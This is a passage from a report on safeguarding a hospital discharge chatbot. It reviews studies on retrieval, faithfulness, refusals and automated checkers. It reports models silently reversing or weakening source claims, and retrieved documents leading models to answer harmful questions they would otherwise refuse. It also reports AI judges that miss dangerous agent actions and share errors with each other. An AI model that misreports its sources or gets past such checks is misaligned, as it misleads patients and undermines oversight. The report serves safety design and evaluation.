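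The last step is to add citations. In the German system, separate software compared each sentence of the finished answer with the retrieved passages and attached the sources that matched. Such a citation shows that a sentence resembles a passage, but doesn't prove that the model used the passage. If the answer contains "Wait two days before restarting" and the source contains "Wait ten days before restarting", the sentences are similar enough for the answer to receive a citation.

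Small losses at each step add up. If each of the six steps independently preserves what the patient needs in 98% of cases (an invented figure), all six do so in 0.98⁶, or 88.6%, of cases. To reach the 99% that the hospital requires for emergencies, each step would need about 99.8%. When an answer is wrong, a tester can narrow down the cause by putting the correct passage in the prompt by hand, without the others. If the answer is then right, the fault lies in splitting, searching, ranking or the presence of the other passages. If it is still wrong, the fault lies in the model or the leaflet.

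### Ten rheumatology chatbots in Germany

The German chatbots are close to what the invented hospital is building. They ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o without retraining, so only the retrieval and the system prompt controlled them. Each had one source, the latest valid German guideline for its disease. The prompt told the model to keep strictly to that guideline, to write in plain language, and to advise patients to see a professional about medication changes or urgent decisions. No hard rule enforced that advice, and the system could not escalate a case to a person. Thirteen centres gave patients the link, and the chatbots produced 6,291 answers in 1,534 sessions. More than a third of the questions concerned medication and monitoring.

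Wilhelmi and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 120B as a judge model to rate every answer on three-point scales. Two rheumatologists had already rated 100 random answers independently. The table shows the share of answers with the top rating and how well the judge agreed with the rheumatologists. AC2 measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Quality | Top rating | Agreement of judge and physicians (AC2) |
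|---|---|---|
| Safety | 95.3% | 0.91 and 0.96 |
| Correctness | 79.1% | 0.82 and 0.74 |
| Completeness | 63.7% | 0.81 and 0.68 |
| Support from the retrieved guideline passages | 45.0% | 0.38 (one physician) |
| Readiness for patients | 21.9% | 0.48 and 0.50 |

The researchers used the same 100 answers to refine the judge's prompts and to measure its agreement, so the right-hand column may flatter it.

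Another 14.9% of answers were partially correct and 6.0% were incorrect. The passages partially supported 44.2% of answers and failed to support 10.9%. The judge rated correctness without regard to the source. If both ratings are right, at least 34.1% of answers (79.1 − 45.0) were fully correct without full support from the guideline. The weak agreement on support makes that number unreliable, but Wilhelmi and colleagues found clinically sound answers that came from the model's training, despite the instruction to use only the guideline. Such an answer does the patient no harm, but the experts who wrote the guideline never endorsed it, and the next answer that comes from training may be wrong.

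Other answers were out of date because they followed the guideline. One chatbot stated that no JAK inhibitors, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, were currently approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. This matched the guideline, but regulators had since approved some. One user commented that two of these drugs, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, are approved for the disease. GPT-4o may well have learned of the approvals in training, but it had been instructed to keep to the guideline.

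A stricter instruction would therefore make the chatbot copy outdated advice more faithfully, while a looser one would produce more answers that nobody has checked. Changing the instruction would also affect how often the chatbot declines. The chatbots declined 263 questions, and a rheumatologist's review found that 45 of them could have been answered from the guidelines, which did not cover the other 218. Of the 190 answers that users marked as bad, 125 had "insufficient" as the reason, which also suggests that one guideline is too small a source. Wilhelmi and colleagues favour adding more verified material. That seems right for the discharge assistant too, since a new leaflet can supply the missing answer without giving the model more freedom.

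The study cannot establish how often such a chatbot gives a dangerous answer. The judge flagged 11 of the 6,291 answers as potentially unsafe, and both rheumatologists confirmed one of them, which said that patients could take cortisone by injection under the skin during a flare. Physicians reviewed the safety of only those 11 answers and the random 100, so nobody knows how many dangerous answers the judge missed. If one answer in 500 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 contains none about 82% of the time, so high agreement on such a sample mostly shows that the judge and the physicians recognise safe answers. Even if the physicians had found nothing dangerous in their 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 189 answers.

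The judge's ratings are also hard to reconcile with each other. It rated 6.0% of answers, about 377, as incorrect, which the paper defines as having major errors with potential for harm, but it flagged only 11 as unsafe. Physicians could learn much more by reading the other 366 or so than by reading another random sample. Wilhelmi and colleagues call for a test on a sample with a higher share of risky questions. They also don't report how many patients described an emergency, so the study gives no estimate of how the application would handle the hospital's 200 emergencies a month.

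### When a source contradicts the model

The German chatbots drew on their training partly because the guideline had gaps. A model may also depart from a source that contains the answer if the source conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 940 pairs of documents, where the two documents in each pair differed in only one claim. In one pair, a large study concludes that infants should sleep on their backs in one document and on their stomachs in the other. The researchers asked 22 models, including several training stages of the same model, to summarise each document.

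A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, or unchanged with a separate disclaimer. The measure is the difference between two rates:

gap = share of faithful summaries when the claim agrees with the model − share when it conflicts

Since the documents are otherwise identical, a general inability to summarise can't explain a gap. A judge model sorted the summaries, and on a sample of 100 its verdicts on whether a summary was faithful always matched the majority verdict of five people.

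| Model | Faithful, claim agrees | Faithful, claim conflicts | Gap in points | Gap when the model reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5% | 85.0% | 13.5 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 32.1 |

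Every model had a gap, and within most families it was wider for the larger models. Preference training, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, widened it most. In Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published training stages, preference training widened the gap from 4.2 points to 31.2.

Models with similar gaps can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. On claims about safety and social bias, Tulu 3 70B reported the opposite of the source in 46.9% of cases, without indicating the change. Claude Sonnet reversed the source in 1.3% of cases and openly refused to summarise in 46.6%. A refusal counts as unfaithful in this study, but a reader will notice it. The phrase "silently override" in the paper's subtitle therefore describes Tulu much better than Claude.

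The conflicting claims were mostly false or offensive, so a model that declined to recommend stomach sleeping may have protected someone. Zahraei and colleagues accept that a model should intervene when a user asks what to do, but they object to hidden changes when the user asks what a document contains. The discharge assistant receives both kinds of question. The worrying case for the hospital is a correct leaflet that differs from the model's training, for instance because the surgeons shortened the interval for restarting a medicine last month. The study didn't include true but unfamiliar claims, so its results don't show how often a model would revert to the old interval. The researchers also repeated the test using one-sentence answers to questions instead of summaries. Averaged over 19 open models, the gap was 30.6 points for claims about safety and bias, 9.5 for ordinary facts and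 mathematics, and 0.5 for contested matters on which models have no firm position. New advice on a sensitive subject is probably most at risk.

Less formal text led to milder changes. When asked directly for summaries of 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models misreported 37.2% to 45.7% of the posts, mostly by weakening the claim. Across all 4,592 responses, they reversed a claim only twice. Weakening is harmless in a summary of a rumour, but in an answer based on a leaflet it can turn "Call the ward today" into "You may want to consider calling the ward".

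Zahraei and colleagues then added an instruction to report the document faithfully, much like "Use only the passages supplied". Faithfulness rose by 17.5 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, and the median improvement over fifteen models was 8.8 points. Only five models exceeded 93% afterwards, and five got worse. Gemma 3 12B lost 6.6 points overall. It had often reported a claim and added a separate disclaimer, but the instruction banned any added "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", which removed the disclaimers. Gemma's faithfulness on social bias fell by 26.3 points.

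Changing the training worked better than changing the prompt. In a model the researchers trained themselves, marking faithful summaries as preferred in the training pairs cut the gap from 21.6 points to 10.7. An operator that rents a model can't change its training, but it can avoid Gemma's problem. The hospital's prompt could tell the model to report the leaflet's content first and then, in a separate sentence, mention any doubt and refer the patient to the pharmacist. If the software logs those sentences, the hospital can also see which leaflets may need revising.

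### Whether added documents weaken refusals

Documents might also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. An and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with retrieval gave more unsafe answers than the same models without it, even when the retrieved documents were harmless. To separate the possible causes, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same subject that didn't include it, and with unrelated documents. All the documents came from Wikipedia. Three automated safety judges voted on each response.

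Every model gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the answer. With such a document, Ministral 3 8B answered 90.7% of harmful questions correctly, up from 26.0% without documents, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 41.3% correctly, up from 6.4%. The rates of unsafe answers were lower than these figures because the judges rated some correct answers harmless. When the documents covered the same subject but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and Qwen 2.5 7B clearly more often. In one case, Qwen said that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it. All five models were safer with unrelated documents than with none, so the added length alone did not cause the increase in unsafe answers.

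Part of that last improvement is less reassuring because it comes from refusals that a better search would remove. With unrelated documents, models more often refused because they couldn't find the answer, and less often because the request was dangerous. Phi-4 declined one question about causing deaths on the road by explaining that its documents were about gardening. Without documents, it had called the request inappropriate and suggested where to get help.

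The hospital's leaflets contain little that would interest a criminal, but they do warn about overdoses. A leaflet that names a dangerous dose to protect patients also gives that information to someone thinking of suicide. Two of the models, Ministral and Qwen, gave notably more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm when a document contained the answer. The test didn't cover medical advice or use a system prompt with safety instructions. It also left out large commercial models, because the questions would have broken the suppliers' terms. The results therefore can't be used to predict how the discharge assistant will behave, but they do show that the hospital has to test refusals with the leaflets in the prompt, because adding them may lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

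### Answers assembled from verbatim passages

An operator who can't accept paraphrase can require exact quotation, but asking the model for it is not enough. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for near-verbatim copies of a document's conclusion, most open models' gaps shrank, but Claude Sonnet's rose to 45.4 points. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) enforce quotation in the software that chooses each token. Their motive is aircraft maintenance, where a mechanic has to follow the approved manual and a paraphrased step may break the rules.

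The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. From then on, software searches the retrieved passages for everything that the model has written since the bracket, and collects the tokens that follow it there. If *F* is the set of those tokens and *l*(*v*) is the score that the model gives to token *v*, the software replaces the score with

*l*′(*v*) = *l*(*v*) if *v* is in *F* or is the closing bracket, and −∞ otherwise.

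A score of −∞ becomes a probability of zero. Suppose a leaflet contains the sentence "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine." After "[Do not take", the model can only continue with "ibuprofen" or close the bracket. Once the bracket is closed, the model can write freely again and can open another bracket at any time.

Signé and colleagues compared this method with a prompt that only asks for quotations in brackets. They tested three open models on four sets of questions: two medical, one general, and one on aeronautics and space. The table gives averages over the four sets.

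| Model | Quotations found word for word, prompt only | With the constraint | Quotation exactly matches the reference, prompt only | With the constraint | Seconds per answer, prompt only | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 100.0% | 20.1% | 21.4% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 63.9% | 98.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1% | 100.0% | 32.8% | 32.6% | 1.3 | 2.9 |

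The few failures seem to occur when the model produces the bracket and the next letter as one token, so the constraint never starts. Without the constraint, Mistral Nemo had the worst result, on free-text medical questions, where only 37.1% of its quotations appeared in the passage. The paper's abstract attributes the low figure to "technical domains", but no model fell below 74% on the aerospace questions. Invented quotations were therefore most common in medicine, the hospital's own field.

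The constraint makes quotations genuine but hardly more relevant. For two of the models, the rate of exact matches with the reference answers barely changed. That rate is low partly because the reference answers in one set are whole sentences, which few quotations match, but the comparison between the two methods still holds. Mistral Nemo even chose worse quotations on the aerospace questions when four irrelevant passages accompanied the right one. The overlap between its quotations and the reference answers fell from 0.54 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

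A genuine quotation can also mislead. The algorithm lets the model start copying anywhere, so it could write "You can [take ibuprofen with this medicine]", which copies most of the leaflet's sentence exactly but reverses its meaning. The words outside the brackets carry no guarantee. The hospital could partly fix this by allowing the model to quote only whole sentences, or whole paragraphs where an exception follows a rule.

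The models also quoted when they had nothing relevant to quote. About a quarter of the aerospace questions had no answer in the passages, and the prompt told the models to reply "No answer" to those. The reported accuracy implies that the models with the constraint answered between about two-fifths and four-fifths of the questions they should have declined. Signé and colleagues describe the models' ability to abstain as strong, with scores above 0.88, but those scores treat answerable questions as the target, and there are about three times as many of those as unanswerable ones.

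The method slowed answers to medical questions with long passages from 1.6 to 2.5 seconds to between 6.0 and 6.6 seconds. The model can't simplify the text it quotes, so a patient would get the guideline's terminology, though this matters less if the source is already a plain leaflet. On average, scores on general measures of similarity to reference answers hardly changed. The aerospace questions came from an existing collection of general reading questions, not from maintenance manuals, so the paper doesn't show how the method performs on the work it is meant for.

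The method also requires control over the choice of each token, which an operator has with an open model on its own computers but usually not with a rented one. The hospital could get much the same effect more simply by having the model return only the numbers of the relevant passages and having ordinary software display those passages unchanged. The stiffer style is probably worth accepting for doses and warning signs, where a small change of wording can do harm, but it isn't for questions about showering.

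### Owners, expiry dates and conflicting leaflets

An exact quotation from the 2023 leaflet is still wrong if the hospital has since changed its practice. Changing the model's settings can't fix that, so the hospital needs a register of its documents. The entries below are invented.

| Document | Owner | Approved | Expires | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting blood thinners | Chief pharmacist | October 2026 | April 2027 | All surgical leaflets, on this subject |
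| Warning signs after surgery | Head of emergency medicine | September 2026 | September 2027 | Everything else |
| Going home after a knee operation | Senior orthopaedic nurse | June 2026 | June 2027 | Nothing |
| Parking and visiting | Facilities manager | January 2026 | January 2028 | Nothing |

The software attaches these entries to every passage when it splits a document. A hard rule can then exclude expired passages before the search begins, which is safer than telling the model to prefer recent ones. When the pharmacist approves a new version, the software has to delete every passage of the old one, or the search may rank the old version above the new one. The severity column of the hazard table can guide the expiry dates, with short periods for medicines and long ones for parking.

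An expiry date would not have prevented the German error about JAK inhibitors, because the chatbot was using the latest valid guideline. A guideline can remain officially valid for years while regulators approve new drugs every few months. The main reason to name an owner is to have someone watching for such events. The owner can add a short dated note that overrides one paragraph of a long document without waiting for the next edition. Owners should remove phrases such as "at present" from leaflets, or replace them with a date. A patient who reads "In June 2026, no drug of this kind had approval" can at least see that the information may have changed.

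Documents with different owners will sometimes disagree. The knee leaflet may tell patients to restart a blood thinner after one day, while the pharmacist's document tells them to wait two. If the search returns both, the model may pick either or blend them. The last column of the register lets software drop the knee leaflet's passage on that subject. To find conflicts before patients do, the hospital can run a search for every topic in its hazard table and have the owner read all the passages it returns. A language model can suggest pairs of passages that seem to disagree, but the pharmacist has to decide which one is right.

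Wilhelmi and colleagues call for this kind of source governance, though they didn't test any particular scheme. The register itself creates a risk. When a leaflet on doses expires, the software removes it, and the assistant has no passage on a subject that patients ask about every day. It may then answer from what it learned in training or quote the closest match, even if it is irrelevant. The software should therefore replace an expired document with a notice that the search can find like any other passage: "We are revising this advice. Please call the hospital pharmacy before you change or restart this medicine."

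## Checking an answer before the user sees it

The document register keeps expired leaflets out of the prompt, but the model can still write a dangerous answer from current ones. A checker can stop such an answer before the patient reads it. Operators can choose among seven kinds of checker or combine several.

| Checker | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | A dose above a fixed limit, a missing compulsory sentence, a banned phrase | The same advice in other words |
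| Trained safety classifier | Harmful text of the kinds in its training data, such as encouragement of self-harm | Polite advice that is wrong for this patient |
| Claim-by-claim comparison with the sources | Claims that the passages contradict or don't support | Omitted warnings and errors in the leaflet |
| Judge model | Bad advice in wording nobody foresaw, and some omissions | Mistakes it would make itself |
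| Agreement between repeated answers | Details the model is guessing | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Formal rule checking | Contradictions between the answer and written rules | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Human review | Errors that take clinical judgement to see | Plausible errors, when the reviewer is hurried or trusts the draft |

### Hard rules, and sentences the software should add itself

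Suppose the assistant writes, "Take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every four hours." Software can calculate that this is 2 × 500 mg × 6 = 6,000 mg a day, above the usual adult maximum of 4,000 mg, and stop the answer. But a program that reads the interval and not the daily limit would also stop the correct instruction in the hospital's leaflet, "every four to six hours, no more than eight tablets in 24 hours".

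Banned phrases have a similar weakness. A rule that blocks "skip tonight's tablet" also blocks "Don't skip tonight's tablet", but allows "leave out this evening's dose".

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much such rules miss, though for AI agents that act on computers rather than for medical answers. He tested 174 text patterns on 1,119 proposed actions, including 560 that a checker should block and 379 that it should allow. The patterns missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked. On two of the three collections of actions they missed about 6%, but the developers had tuned or patched the patterns on those same cases. On the third, which covered cloud services and other areas that the patterns didn't target, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. The hospital should expect its own rules to perform much better on the cases they were based on than on new ones.

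If a sentence must appear in every answer, the software can add it after the model has finished instead of checking whether the model wrote it. Suppose every in-scope answer has to end with "If you get worse, phone the ward on the number in your discharge letter." If the model follows that instruction 98% of the time (an invented rate), 190 of the hospital's 9,500 in-scope answers a month will lack the sentence. A rule that searches for it would find those 190, but it would also flag an answer where the model had written "Ring the ward if things get worse" instead. If the software adds the sentence, every answer will have it unless the software breaks. The instruction can also be removed from the prompt, which should help the model follow the others.

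The emergency warning is harder because it belongs in only some answers, so something has to recognise the emergency first. The software should then print the warning itself instead of having the model write it. The model's own text can still contradict the warning. "This could be an emergency. Call the emergency number now" does little good if the next line is "Swelling is normal, so try not to worry." In an emergency, the hospital should show only fixed text, or hold the model's text until another checker has approved it.

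### Classifiers, repeated answers and formal rules

A trained safety classifier works like the small classifiers that screen for off-topic messages, but it has learned from examples of harmful text. A general classifier is unlikely to flag advice to skip a blood thinner, because the advice looks nothing like the threats and insults it was trained to detect. OpenAI's moderation service blocked fewer than half of the harmful medical questions in the test described earlier, and a calm, well-written answer is probably harder to catch than a harmful question.

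Checking by agreement relies on the randomness in how a model picks its words. The software generates the answer five times, at about five times the cost, and compares the meanings. If the patient restarts the medicine after two days in three versions and after one day in the other two, the model is probably guessing, and the software blocks the answer. The method cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time, such as one caused by an outdated leaflet. The software should also reword the question between runs, because Dong and colleagues found that repeating identical runs overstates a model's consistency.

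Formal rule checking turns the answer into logic. Suppose the hospital has written down the rule

takes(*p*, warfarin) → ¬ may take(*p*, ibuprofen)

which means that a patient *p* on the blood thinner warfarin may not take ibuprofen. The assistant answers a warfarin patient with "Ibuprofen is fine for the pain." A translation step turns this into "may take(*p*, ibuprofen)", and a program called a solver proves that the statement contradicts the rule. The proof is certain, but the translation isn't, because a language model usually does it and has to decide what to do with words such as "usually fine". The solver also needs to know that this patient takes warfarin. The method suits short, closed rulebooks better than medicine. Air Canada's ban on claiming a bereavement fare after travel would have been easy to write as a rule, and the chatbot's answer plainly broke it.

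### Comparing an answer with its sources, claim by claim

A single score for a whole answer may hide one dangerous statement among four correct ones. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks medical answers one claim at a time. A language model first splits the answer into claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Negations and conditions go into the relation, as in "reduces pain when taken with food", so that splitting doesn't lose them. A checker then compares each claim with the retrieved passages. It labels the claim supported if a passage states it, contradicted if a passage states the opposite, and neutral if the passages don't show whether it is true.

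For example, the discharge assistant might write: "You can take paracetamol for the pain. Ibuprofen won't make you bleed. You can shower with the dressing on, and swimming is fine after a week."

| Claim | Label | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol / treats / pain | Supported | Yes |
| Ibuprofen / does not cause / bleeding | Contradicted | Yes |
| Patient / can shower with / dressing on | Supported | No |
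| Patient / can swim after / one week | Neutral | No |

Ji and colleagues count a claim as safety-critical if it links a drug to a disease or to a side effect. Their main scores are

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

contradiction rate = contradicted claims / all claims

safety error = contradicted safety-critical claims / all safety-critical claims

The invented answer scores 2/4 = 50% for faithfulness, 25% for contradiction and 1/2 = 50% for safety error. These formulas don't count necessary warnings that the answer left out. "Restart your blood thinner on Friday" might also fall outside the safety-critical group, because it is about timing and doesn't mention a disease or side effect. The hospital would have to define that group from its hazard table.

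A passage can also seem to support a dangerous claim because it leaves something out. In the paper's example, the claim is that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved text doesn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction, so the text checker puts the probability of support at 0.93. Ji and colleagues add a second signal from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about which drugs treat or cause which conditions. For this claim it returns 0.05. If *p* is the text checker's probability and *s* the graph's score, the final score *P* is given by

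logit(*P*) = *β* logit(*p*) + (1 − *β*) logit(*s*) if *p* > 0.7 and *s* < 0.3, and *P* = *p* otherwise,

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and *β* is a weight. With *β* at about 0.26, the two numbers combine to 0.18, the value in the paper, and the claim no longer counts as supported.

The researchers tried two graphs on answers from three medical models. The figures below come from the paper's main results table because the averages in its text don't match it.

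| Model that wrote the answers | Second signal | Faithfulness | Contradiction rate | Safety error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2 7B | None | 62.3% | 20.7% | 19.6% |
| | DRKG | 68.6% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| | BioPortal | 69.6% | 9.1% | 16.8% |
| Med42 8B | None | 67.3% | 24.3% | 28.9% |
| | DRKG | 58.4% | 25.7% | 19.6% |
| | BioPortal | 69.1% | 22.4% | 23.7% |
| Meditron3 8B | None | 52.7% | 14.6% | 29.0% |
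| | DRKG | 59.6% | 27.3% | 27.2% |
| | BioPortal | 54.6% | 13.5% | 25.7% |

Each model's answers are the same in all three of its rows, and only the checking differs. A lower safety error therefore means that the checker labelled fewer claims as contradicted, not that patients got safer answers. This is an improvement only if the removed labels were wrong. For Meditron3, swapping one graph for the other halves the contradiction rate. Ji and colleagues blame DRKG's gaps, since it covers 62.7% of the pairs of terms in the claims and BioPortal covers 94.2%. This explanation fits Meditron3 but not Med-Qwen2, where adding DRKG halved the contradiction rate. The rise in faithfulness with BioPortal is also odd, because the rule above can only lower a claim's support. The rise must come from some other step, perhaps the one that turns scores into labels.

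The published comparison with human annotators doesn't settle which labels are right. Where the text checker and the combined checker disagreed on whether a claim had support, annotators reportedly agreed with the combined checker 69.8% of the time and with the text checker 63.4% of the time. Those shares should add up to 100%, because on a yes-or-no question an annotator can agree with only one of the two.

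The checker is also weakest at identifying contradicted claims, which is where the hospital needs it most. It gave the same label as GPT-4.1, its teacher model, for 87.4% of claims. On contradicted claims alone, its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of contradictions it finds and the share of its alarms that are correct, was 41.3%. A checker that found 41% of contradictions, with 41% of its alarms correct, would get about that score. GPT-4.1's labels are also an uncertain standard. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave the same label to 96.2% of claims about research abstracts but to only 32.1% of claims in answers to health questions posted on Reddit. The discharge assistant's patients write much more like the people on Reddit.

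Ji and colleagues recommend their tool for screening and debugging, with human oversight, and the results don't justify a stronger recommendation. The hospital could still apply the method strictly to doses and warning signs, blocking any claim that lacks explicit support. A neutral label would then count as a failure, and the swimming advice would fail if the hospital included it in the strict check.

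### A second language model as checker

A judge model can receive the question, the passages and the finished answer, and check the answer for anything dangerous or missing. It is the only automatic checker in the table with a fair chance of detecting that the man with the swollen calf got no warning. Yang tested several judges on the same agent actions he had used to test his text patterns.

| Judge | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions stopped |
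|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, partly replaced by 4.8 | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 20.1% |

Sonnet 4.6 missed the fewest dangerous actions and stopped one safe action in five. In an older run, which the operator also recorded as Sonnet 4.6, the judge's instructions listed examples of threats, and it missed 6.8% of dangerous actions and stopped 1.6% of safe ones. Nobody can confirm which version that run used, but the difference suggests that a judge's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. When Yang requested Opus 5, the service used Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches, and usually the only sign was a field in the log. An operator that tunes a threshold for one version should therefore record which version replies.

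Catch rates are roughly similar for medical text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with omissions, left-right confusions and other errors planted in 200 radiology reports. GPT-4, now an old model, caught 82.7% of the errors, while senior radiologists caught 89.3% and less senior ones 80.0%. It took 3.5 seconds per report, compared with 25.1 for the fastest human. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that Gemini and GPT, run one after the other, found real faults in recently updated German cancer guidelines, including mathematical errors in a formula that sorts leukaemia patients by risk. The hospital could check its leaflets the same way, although the document owner would have to sort the real faults from the false alarms.

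A judge only helps if it checks the answer against the source. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs drafted by a smaller Claude model, using a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time. The reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer look-ups per draft. The hospital should therefore give its judge the relevant passages, make it compare each claim with them, and not tell it that the assistant is usually right.

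### What one checker does to 9,300 answers

Suppose 1% of the assistant's 9,300 routine answers are unsafe, and a checker catches 90% of those but wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. All three rates are invented, though the last two are close to what Yang measured for Haiku.

| Answer | Stopped | Shown to the patient | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 84 | 9 | 93 |
| Safe | 460 | 8,747 | 9,207 |
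| All | 544 | 8,756 | 9,300 |

The checker reduces unsafe answers from 93 a month to 9, at the price of 460 good answers. Only 84 of the 544 alarms, some 15%, are real. In general, if a share *u* of answers is unsafe, the checker catches a share *c* of those, and it stops a share *f* of the safe ones, then

share of alarms that are real = *uc* / (*uc* + (1 − *u*)*f*)

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would lift the share of alarms that are real only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would lift it to 48%. If a hospital improves its assistant so that unsafe answers fall from 1% to 0.1%, the same checker still stops about 460 safe answers, and fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Staff who read the alarms will then probably stop reading them carefully.

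Some products produce a higher share of false alarms than a hospital would like. According to the same radiology review, one commercial language tool flagged 898 reports for confusing left and right, and 64% of them were false alarms.

### When two checkers miss the same answers

The hospital might add a second checker of equal strength and block an answer if either one flags it. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second catches 90% of the 9 unsafe answers that the first missed, and about 1 a month gets through. If the second catches only half of them, about 5 a month get through.

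Measured rates are closer to the second case. In Yang's test, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2% (29 actions). Each judge therefore caught only about half of what the other missed. Combining Opus with the text patterns worked better. Together they missed 7 actions (1.3%), almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent, although the patterns alone did slightly worse than either judge.

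Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

where *P* is the share of cases that all the checkers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Haiku and Opus together are worth ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. The patterns with Opus are worth about 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped very little. A judge from DeepSeek, paired with the others, gave between 1.3 and 1.4 layers.

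Other studies find the same pattern on other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies, so an operator who buys the two best models available gets a less independent check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude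 and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Kim and colleagues used models as judges to link choosing the same wrong answer on an exam with failing to notice a mistake in another model's answer. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it correct, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company. A hospital that rents a large model to check a small one from the same supplier is relying on this kind of judge.

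Some causes defeat every checker at once. *SAGE* (2026) gives a simple bound for this. If such a cause occurs with probability at most *γ*, and the checkers otherwise miss independently at rates *ε*₁ to *ε*ₖ, then

P(all miss) ≤ *γ* + *ε*₁ × *ε*₂ × … × *ε*ₖ

If *γ* is 2% and checkers each miss 10% (invented figures), the bound is 3% for two checkers and 2.1% for three, and adding more cannot bring it below 2%. The 2023 leaflet on restarting a medicine is a cause of this kind, because a claim-by-claim comparison, a judge given the same leaflet and a vote among repeated answers will all accept the outdated interval. The pharmacist's expiry date therefore helps more here than a fourth checker.

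Combining different mechanisms therefore seems wiser than adding more judges. But Yang's data couldn't prove that the patterns and the judges fail independently, and no attacker was trying to get past both. Even if two checks are independent, a rule that misses half the cases will still miss half of the cases that the other check misses.

A second checker also adds false alarms. If false alarms are independent, two checkers that each stop 5% of safe answers will together stop about 898 a month. The hospital could instead stop an answer only when both checkers flag it, which would cut false alarms to about 23 a month but let through 14 to 18 unsafe answers, more than a single checker would. It makes sense to let either checker stop an answer about doses and to require both to stop an answer about parking.

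### What happens after a failed check

Stopping an answer leaves the patient without one, so the hospital has to decide what appears instead.

| Action | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block, with a short notice | Questions where silence does no harm, such as recipes | The patient gives up or asks a less careful chatbot |
| Rewrite and check again | A claim without support that the model can drop | The new version gets past the checker without being safer |
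| Fixed answer | Doses and warning signs | The text may not fit the case |
| Escalate to a person | Possible emergencies, and cases no fixed answer covers | Nobody is there to receive it |

Rewriting a draft that fails the check is attractive because the patient still gets a full answer. The software returns the draft to the model with the reason for the failure, such as "No passage supports the claim about swimming." But each extra attempt gives an unsafe answer another chance to pass. Suppose the model keeps producing unsafe answers to a question and the checker misses each with a probability of 10%, independently. The chance that one gets through within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A sensible limit is one rewrite, with a fixed answer sent if that also fails.

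*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that monitors intensive care patients and has a language model explain each alert in prose. If the explanation fails a check, the software replaces it with a fixed template. Nobody has yet validated that component in clinical use. For the discharge assistant, the template for a failed dose answer could be: "I can't give you a reliable answer about this medicine. Please don't change the dose before you have spoken to the hospital pharmacy." The exception in the prompt applies here too, since a patient with swollen lips must not wait for the pharmacy.

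Escalating actions to a human can make a checker look better than it is. One of Yang's judges, recorded as GPT-5.5, recommended human review for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If those count as caught, its miss rate is 1.4%, the best result of any judge. If nobody reviews them, the miss rate is 9.8%, about the same as the others.

### People who review drafts

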